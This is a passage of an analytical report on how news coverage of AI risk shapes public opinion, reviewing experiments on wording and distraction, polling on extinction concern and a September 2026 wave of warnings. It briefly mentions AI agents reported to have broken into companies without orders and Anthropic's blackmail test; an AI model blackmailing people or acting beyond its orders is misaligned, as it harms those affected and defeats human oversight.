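An inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of human-like wording from the effect of leaving out the company's mistakes. Researchers could write four reports of the same break-in, varying whether the report uses human-like wording and whether it mentions the company's mistakes, then ask several thousand people who was responsible. None of the experiments described here did this.

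### Why one sitting cannot test years of exposure

Nearly nine in ten participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had used a chatbot, and they had probably read human-like descriptions of AI for years. Half an hour of plain wording is unlikely to undo that. The two groups may have given similar answers because wording has no effect, or because everyone had absorbed its effect before the study began. A single-session experiment would produce the same data either way. The researchers say that small effects could build up over time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, calls for controlled studies that follow people for longer.

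Existing surveys cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of wording. Paul Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same Americans more than once and found that their use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI. But people who choose to read technology news differ from those who don't, and the survey did not assign them articles in different styles.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a daily survey that asks American adults whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people, or about 11 people a day. Researchers could average these estimates by month and compare them with how often journalists used human-like language. But phrases such as "going rogue" spread after alarming events, and the events themselves could lower support.

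A better study would control what people read for about a year. Researchers could offer volunteers a free news app that carried the same AI stories in two versions. One version would describe AI systems with words like "decide", "want" and "escape", and the other would avoid such words. Half the volunteers would receive each version. Both would contain the same facts about what the company and its staff did. The app would record which stories people opened.

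Such a study would need many more people than the experiments so far. By a standard calculation, it would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. If 30% dropped out during the year, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,500 people in total for two groups. Hou and colleagues had around 360 readers for each wording, which gave them the same chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

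The most useful measurement would come at the end, when everyone would read the same report of a new incident, say who was responsible, and explain in their own words why it happened. If a year of human-like wording had changed how people think about AI, the two groups should interpret the report differently. The researchers could repeat the questions six months later to see whether the difference lasted. They would learn most from people who had read little about AI before the study, such as teenagers, because earlier coverage would have influenced them less.

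Volunteers would still see human-like language everywhere else, which would make the groups more alike. A null result would therefore not prove that a lifetime of such language is harmless, but it would answer an editor's narrower question of whether changing one outlet's style makes any difference to its readers. Newsrooms might help with such a study, as they did for King and colleagues.

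## Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics such as Hanna, Bender and Lennard say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. If they mean that frightened readers stop caring about biased algorithms, misinformation or lost jobs, they are probably wrong. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without consistently lowering concern about present harms. But the critics may also mean that editors, legislators and funders give those harms less time and money. The experiments did not test that, so the evidence comes from counts of articles, laws, grants and research papers.

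### Does one worry push out another?

Some psychologists think people have a limited stock of worry, an idea known as the finite pool of worry. Suppose a woman rates her worry about biased hiring software at 7 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 3. If her total is fixed, an article that raises her worry about extinction to 5 should lower her worry about the software to about 5. If worries rise together, the same article might raise her worry about the software to 7.5 by making her more suspicious of AI in general. If the two worries are unrelated, her worry about the software should stay at 7.

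The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another, or at least doesn't weaken it. People who learn of a new danger in something, he says, rarely come to see its other dangers as smaller. He also thinks that most measures against one kind of AI risk either help with the other or don't make it worse. But he accepts that anyone with a limited budget has to choose, and that listing many dangers can backfire in politics, because opponents pick the one they find weakest and ignore the rest.

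If people have a limited stock of worry, the Covid-19 pandemic should have reduced their concern about climate change. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, news and Twitter data from the United States, Italy and China. It found that as people became more worried about Covid-19 and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. Other researchers have reported declines, including during armed conflicts, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed.

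If Sisco and colleagues are right, people can stay worried about a problem while paying less attention to it. An experiment that measures only worry could therefore miss some of the distraction that critics of extinction stories describe.

### The three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

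One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about present dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in the answers would reflect the content rather than the writing.

The February study measured what the researchers called capability by asking participants how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The researchers later realised that this question could mix up how likely a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened, and in June they asked all three questions. The table compares people who read the existential-risk headlines with the control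 group.

| What people judged | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
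| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many tests their 69 registered hypotheses required.

The only sign of displacement is the −0.42 in the last row. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened. This result narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051), and it did not appear again in the larger June study. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June results are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point questions about present harms.

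Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is somewhat surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. Some participants may not have taken the existential outcomes literally.

In the February study, reading about extinction raised concern about present harms as well. The increase in the June study was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than Mowshowitz suggests, since he thought the results showed a clear increase. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide between extinction and present harms, but they can't show whether the two worries rise together or are independent.

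The result fits the view of at least one prominent critic of AI hype, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. When the paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

### What a rating can't measure

Like the experiments on wording, these studies tested people in a single sitting. Someone following the news in September 2026 could have read five such headlines every morning for weeks.

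Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. A participant can give both a 9, but editors have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks, which does force a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Hoes described the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

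*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. Even if everyone in Hoes and Gilardi's sample sympathized with a man wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm, their sympathy wouldn't help him if the legislature never held a hearing on hiring algorithms.

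### An early check on attention and money

Swoboda and colleagues took much of their evidence on public attention and funding from an analysis that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, wrote in late 2023. Grunewald acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. The warnings in spring 2023 had caused a jump in interest in existential risk. If those warnings distracted from present harms, interest in those harms and support for the people working on them should have fallen afterwards.

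Google searches for well-known critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and for organisations that work on present harms, mostly held steady or rose after the spring. But overall interest in AI was also growing, which could have hidden a distraction effect, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the two. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower than the model would otherwise predict, while those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were 0.3 higher. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumed that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

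Grants also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun deciding on the second one before the warnings. Grunewald also looked at only two foundations and three recipients.

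The evidence from governments was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said an international meeting should focus on global dangers, and that countries could deal with problems such as bias themselves or through existing international talks. Grunewald considered each piece of this evidence weak by itself, but thought the pieces together gave some reason to doubt that a distraction had occurred.

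### Newsrooms and legislatures since then

Newspapers seem to have kept covering present harms, at least before September 2026. The count by Allaham and colleagues suggested this, and *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. Neither study can show how much more coverage present harms would have received without stories about extinction.

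Extinction hardly came up in the reports of American state AI committees. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from the 18 committees that had published one, all but one of them in 2023 or later. None mentioned the risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human wishes, although 48% of the research sources used for comparison did. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports.

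In those reports, the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and for farming they named no risks at all. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes something similar in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where 10 of the 16 witnesses came from industry. Speakers presented the benefits of AI as more important than any current harm or risk. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written about the danger of AI escaping human control, told the senators that the technology was worth at least $14 quadrillion. If anything distracted these politicians from present harms, it was more likely the promise of wealth and cures for cancer than fear of extinction.

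State laws mostly address present problems too. *The State of State AI*, a review by the privacy think tank FPF, lists health care and chatbots among the most common subjects in 2025. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen concerned companion chatbots, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. Only Illinois was about to pass a safety law for the most advanced models, as California and New York had done in 2025.

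Brennen's review found that broad legal protection against discrimination by algorithms had almost completely collapsed, which looks more like what the critics fear. Colorado had greatly weakened the law it passed in 2024. But the federal government had been trying to stop states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state laws that he considered too burdensome. This federal pressure is a more direct explanation than fear of extinction, which had produced few state laws.

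### Research papers

Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and turned politicians' attention from present harms to existential threats. As evidence, Silva used an AI model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers, meaning those about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Ethics papers, which deal with harm to people and groups, stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, although their share at the technical conferences alone fell to 4.2% by 2025.

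Ethics papers kept a steady share of the growing conferences, so their number rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers fell into the categories closest to catastrophe, such as deception by AI systems or tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers who study how a model works internally may still have catastrophe in mind, but these counts are poor evidence that extinction research drove out research on present harms.

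Silva's evidence of neglect is better. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But a field can ignore a problem without taking anything away from the people who study it, and papers focused on race increased from 17 to 69 over the same period. To find out whether safety research took money from ethics research, researchers would need to trace the grants, as Grunewald began to do.

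### What remains untested

The best test of the claim that extinction stories make readers less concerned about present harms did not support it, though a small or slow effect is still possible. The claim about institutions is untested. The counts up to July 2026 show no large displacement, but nobody knows what they would have been without the extinction debate. They also all predate September, when politicians had, in the words of a Los Angeles Times columnist, "fallen over each other" to propose laws restraining AI research.

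Anyone who studies that month's news will have to decide what counts as displacement. Suppose a newspaper published 10 stories about AI in one week in August, 1 on extinction and 9 on present harms. In one week in September it published 30, 18 on extinction and 12 on present harms. Present harms fell from 90% of its AI coverage to 40%, but the number of stories about them rose by three. The critics would have a stronger case if the paper had dropped an investigation into a hiring algorithm to make room for the extinction stories.

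## Does repeated coverage build concern or wear it out?

In the spring of 2026, 45% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, almost the same share as in April 2023. During those three years of warnings, the share fell by ten points and then recovered. Research on other repeated messages offers reasons to expect both a fall and a rise in concern, and the polls can rule out only some of them.

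### What repetition does to other messages

Hearing a claim again makes it seem a little truer. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked college students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. Ratings rose for false statements as well as true ones.

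Most of that gain came with the second hearing. Hassan and Barber found the same in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), in which some people saw a statement up to 27 times. Each further repeat added less than the one before. If news works similarly, a tenth story about extinction should add much less to the claim's believability than a second.

Repetition may slightly increase belief even in absurd claims. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand reported in 2018 that it had no effect on statements such as "the Earth is a perfect square", but in 2022 Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille tested highly implausible statements again and found a small average increase in belief. Repeated coverage might therefore make someone who regards AI extinction as science fiction slightly more likely to believe it. But these experiments used uncontested trivia. Newspaper readers also read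 that the danger is hype, and repetition should make that claim seem truer too.

Repetition can also annoy people. *Message Fatigue* (So, Kim and Cohen, 2017) examined health campaigns and described people who felt they had heard too much about subjects such as safe sex and found the messages redundant and tedious. In the 1979 study by Cacioppo and Petty, students heard the same argument one, three or five times. They agreed with it more after three hearings than after one, but less after five, when they were thinking up more objections. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) pooled experiments on adverts and put the peak at about ten exposures. Neither number is likely to apply to AI news, because a resignation, a break-in and a leaked prospectus are different stories even when the underlying warning is the same.

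The evidence on false alarms is the most contradictory. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more in parts of the United States where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. But in Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, a county's false-alarm rate predicted neither whether people took shelter nor what they thought the rate was. Dow and Cutter's *Crying Wolf* (1998), on two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996, found that an unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time. The studies may disagree partly because Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the other two teams relied on people's accounts of what they did and why.

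It is harder to tell when a warning about AI has failed than when a tornado warning has. A tornado warning covers a particular area and usually expires within an hour, so residents soon know whether anything came. Coxon wrote only that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so if people are still here in 2031, his defenders can say that the world was lucky. The deadline for Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents falls between March and September 2027, but the warning applies only if there is no slowdown. In the meantime, smaller events, such as the break-ins of July 2026, can look like partial confirmation. If people lose trust in warnings about AI, they will probably lose it gradually, as they come to feel that nothing ever happens. That is much harder to detect in data than a town ignoring a siren.

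### One question over three years

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare because most surveys are taken once. The polling company YouGov, however, has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The 2023 readings come from YouGov's April poll of 20,810 adults and its November poll of 1,989. MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the December 2024 reading. Two more come from YouGov (2025), and the latest national reading comes from YouGov (2026).

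| When | Very or somewhat concerned | Change | Larger than chance would easily produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | | |
| November 2023 | 43% | −3 | Borderline |
| December 2024 | 36% | −7 | Yes |
| March 2025 | 37% | +1 | No |
| June 2025 | 43% | +6 | Just |
| April 2026 | 45% | +2 | No |

The last column is a rough calculation. YouGov reports a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 poll, which had 1,099 respondents. The margin for a change between two polls of that size is about five points, because both figures are uncertain. This assumes that the March 2025 sample was about as large. The fall after 2023 and the recovery by 2026 are therefore probably real, but the smaller changes may be sampling error.

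The share of Americans who are "very concerned" has not grown. It was 19% in April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. Opinion seems to have shifted more among people who weren't worried. The share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in April 2026, while the share who weren't sure rose from 11% to 18%. Years of coverage may have made some sceptics less certain without making them afraid.

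The series has flaws even though the wording stayed the same. The later polls covered adult citizens rather than all adults. The question was also the third of three in April 2023 but the last of 30 published questions in 2026, after others about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether people trusted AI with decisions about deadly force. People who have just thought about those topics may give a gloomier answer.

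### Why concern fell and recovered

Americans' concern rose in 2025 as the stories accumulated, which suggests that fatigue alone didn't cause the earlier dip, though it may have contributed. MarketingProfs reports that at the low point in December 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The more knowledgeable group was also the most likely to have heard many warnings, but worried people may read more about AI in the first place.

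Polls about concern could also miss fatigue. Sisco and colleagues found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but worried about it no less. Someone weary of AI stories could likewise stop reading them but remain worried. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale by September 2026, when 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

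Concern may instead follow the news, rising when warnings are on the front page and fading when they disappear. YouGov first polled days after the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, so the 46% may have been temporarily high. By December 2024, the novelty of that spring's warnings had worn off. This is a natural explanation for the dip, but testing it properly would require comparing the polls with a monthly count of extinction stories.

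British data suggest that a burst of coverage can leave people's first associations with AI unchanged. During the week of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when newspapers carried many warnings about humanity's future, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to human survival. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially the same as in its previous survey. However, a first thought is a better measure of salience than of concern, so people may have become more worried without changing their answers.

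A third possible explanation is real events, especially for the rise between March and June 2025. Anthropic disclosed its first blackmail test in May, but Americans were becoming more negative about almost everything to do with AI at that time. According to YouGov, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and a decline in face-to-face contact each rose by five points, and distrust of AI's accuracy rose by seven.

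A story about blackmail is unlikely to explain why more people worried about face-to-face contact. Opinions of AI also seem to have begun worsening earlier, since negative expectations grew by six points between December and March while concern about extinction grew by one. Perhaps people who had come to dislike AI for ordinary reasons then found the extinction warnings easier to believe. Fear for their own jobs doesn't seem to have caused the change, since about 35% of workers worried about losing work or pay to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025.

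### Two parties moving apart

The national average hides a large political change in concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The average alone gives no sign that three more years of coverage affected concern.

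| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but barely changed among moderates in both parties.

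YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found a similar split on extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By mid-September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Some or all of the 2026 interviews may have taken place before Coxon resigned, and Pew finished its survey before the July break-ins, so the September coverage can't be the main cause of the split.

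Politics is a better explanation than general weariness for why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. President Trump has embraced AI and dismissed talk of its dangers, and people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Critch and Krueger feared this politicisation in 2020, although few people could have guessed then which party would take which side. A speaker at a public library now faces listeners who may have heard the same number of warnings and drawn opposite conclusions depending on how they vote.

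### The September 2026 coverage as a natural experiment

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 came close to being a natural experiment, in which something outside researchers' control suddenly changes what people are exposed to and researchers compare people before and after. News about extinction went from occasional to unavoidable within days, and several polling companies were soon asking about it.

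The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll *Politico* commissioned from the research firm Public First, which interviewed 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a smaller poll that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos finished on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll released its results ten days later in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

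| Poll | When | What Americans said |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Most worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and even more that people would use it to harm others |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society |
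| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

The 63% and the 73% made headlines, but they show very little about the effect of the coverage because neither has a matching figure from August. Both may have been almost as high before anyone had heard of Coxon. *Politico*'s poll also covered Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. This suggests that concern wasn't confined to the United States, but people in the other five countries had read about the warnings too, so none can serve as an unexposed comparison group.

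Quinnipiac does have earlier data on a different question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The share expecting more harm therefore rose in the year before March, then changed little through the summer's break-ins and the most intense month of AI warnings so far. Gallup (2026) also found that opinion had worsened before September, with the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly falling from 31% in 2025 to 27%.

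That result counts against the idea that such a burst of coverage spreads fear to every use of AI, and it fits what Hoes and Gilardi found in their largest experiment. The warnings could still have had an effect, since a person who becomes afraid of extinction has no particular reason to change their mind about customer-service chatbots.

Rogue AI had not become the leading fear either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The CBS poll found the same order. Even after weeks of news about agents that broke into companies without orders, more people still worried about human criminals, soldiers or governments. Educators could start from that worry, since a listener who already worries about misuse doesn't need to be persuaded that AI can be dangerous.

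The political gap was still wide on 18–21 September, which suggests that the coverage had not brought everyone to the same view. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The gap was smaller in *Politico*'s poll, in which about 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to the Russian news agency Interfax.

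### Is a three-point rise real?

Reuters/Ipsos is the only September poll with a comparable figure from the month before. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents, the rise is too small to show that extinction warnings turned the public against AI.

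Suppose August's poll was the same size and both polls were simple random samples. The standard error of a percentage measures how much the percentage would typically vary from one sample to the next. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people polled.

- For August, the square root of 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 is 0.0134, or 1.34 points.
- For September, the square root of 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 is 0.0136, or 1.36 points.
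- For the difference, the square root of 1.34² + 1.36² is about 1.9 points.

Multiplying 1.9 by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.7 points, so the true change could plausibly range from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two polls like these would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

That slightly favors the headline, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds uncertainty. Reuters published a margin of error of 3 points for one poll, which implies about 4.2 points for the difference between two. Rounding can also exaggerate a change, since 36.4% and 38.6% would appear as 36% and 39%. Being the highest reading since March is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If Reuters/Ipsos asked every month and opinion never moved, September would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

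The data are still compatible with a real increase of three points. If only the 69% who had followed the news changed their views, that increase would mean a rise of more than four points among them. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point change.

### How the question changes the number

Differences between polls can look like changes in opinion when they mostly reflect question wording. Someone comparing YouGov's 45% in April with Quinnipiac's 73% in September might conclude that fear of extinction had risen sharply. But someone comparing the 46% of Americans in YouGov's April poll who expected AI's effects on society to be negative with the 39% from Reuters/Ipsos might conclude that Americans had become less pessimistic.

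| What people said about AI and extinction | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| It is among the three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% | August 2025 |
| It is likely to make humanity extinct (registered voters) | 27% | May–June 2026 |
| They are concerned that it will end the human race | 45% | April 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | 63% | September 2026 |
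| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |

The 27% comes from the poll that Jain describes, and the 16% from YouGov (2025), which let people pick up to three causes from a list. Two months earlier, YouGov had found 43% concerned about extinction caused by AI. On a list, AI competes with other disasters, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), perhaps because 56% of Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change.

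"Concerned" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people think extinction is likely, or that they think it improbable but so terrible that even a small chance worries them. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could honestly answer "very concerned". Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with than YouGov's, because Quinnipiac asks about systems that don't exist yet and could potentially threaten survival, while YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race.

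The polls also differ in how easily people can avoid answering. In YouGov's April poll, 18% of respondents said they weren't sure. In *Politico*'s poll 15% gave no answer, compared with only about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave an opinion, the share is 54% for YouGov and 74% for both *Politico* and Quinnipiac. So the ten-point gap between the two September polls could be entirely due to how many people expressed an opinion. The remaining 20-point gap between those polls and YouGov's could come from the wording, the September coverage or both, and it's impossible to tell which from these figures.

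Editors have choices even after the pollster has finished. *Politico*'s respondents chose between five descriptions of the risk or gave no answer:

- 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.
- 20% saw a significant risk.
- 26% saw a moderate risk.
- 15% saw a very small risk.
- 7% saw no risk.

Adding the top three answers gives 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes *Politico* as writing that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Strictly speaking, people who see a very small risk also think AI could do this, and including them gives 78%. Counting only those who see a significant risk or worse gives 37%. Any of the three figures would be accurate if the headline explained it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described the same answers as terror, although the question didn't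 ask about terror.

The wording of a poll question can steer people toward an answer. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Here too, 63% said yes, and Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports 17% saying no. Answering no meant ruling out every dangerous use of AI after reading a list of examples, which few people would be confident enough to do.

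A broader question can even produce a lower number. In a separate survey, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology", with AI not named, would end the human race, four points below the April 2026 figure for AI. Anyone afraid that AI will do it should also be afraid that a technology will, so the broader figure should be at least as high. The gap may be due to chance, or the words "artificial intelligence" may bring to mind a danger that "technology" does not.

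Many people also hold views that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reported an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both majorities are real, more than a tenth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a fairly stupid system in charge of weapons could do enormous damage, but together they are quite different from the argument that campaigners have been repeating. Agreement with a frightening statement in a poll is weak evidence of what a person thinks would happen.

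The simplest way to measure the effect of September would be to repeat an old question with its old wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania is well placed to do this. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, one in February and March and one in June and July, that asked the same core questions. Each surveyed about 1,300 people from a randomly recruited panel. A third round would show how opinion had changed since before the July break-ins, though it couldn't separate their effect from that of the resignations. Asking whether people were tired of hearing about the dangers of AI would help to distinguish those who no longer worried from those who still worried but had stopped reading about them.

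## Does concern lead to action and preparation?

American voters who expect AI to cause human extinction are hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading political issue. The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain describes the results. In the poll, 27% expected extinction and 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so about 2% did both and about 4% named AI without expecting extinction.

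| Share of all voters | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with 5% or 6% of the others, and rounding alone could explain that difference. A voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and health care, may care about it a great deal, so the title of Jain's article overstates the finding when it describes the 25% as people who "don't care".

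Jain thinks the danger of AI stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but before it ended, they gave little sign of how much this would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. If he is right, polls taken before a crisis don't reliably predict what voters will do after it.

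*Effective AI Outreach* points to a similar gap in a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. An estimated 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. These could be different people, but fewer than 10% worried a lot, so more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely did not. Some may have expected to die of something else first, since only 9% thought extinction was that likely within ten years.

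The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave an early sign of whether the September coverage had changed voters' priorities. CBS News (2026) reported that voters in exit polls most often named the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. HeadTopics' *Exit Polls Reveal Economy And Affordability Driven Democratic Victory* puts the economy at 39%, democracy at 32% and immigration at 14%. All other answers shared the remaining 15%, so few voters can have put AI first, even if the poll offered it as a choice.

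Data centres did much better as a voting issue. According to HeadTopics, 56% of voters said the issue had played a crucial or major role in their vote, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building them in their own community. In answer to similar questions, more voters said the same of affordability (89%) and the war with Iran (74%). These figures show that views on data centres affected how many people voted, but they don't show the same for AI's threat to human survival.

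### What fear-appeal research predicts

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte set out an influential account of how such messages work, known as the extended parallel process model. Suppose a woman receives a leaflet warning that her street may flood. According to the model, she goes through these steps:

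1. She judges the threat, asking herself how bad a flood would be and how likely it is to reach her house. If she isn't worried, she throws the leaflet away.
2. If she is worried, she judges the remedy, asking whether sandbags would keep the water out and whether she could get hold of them and put them in place.
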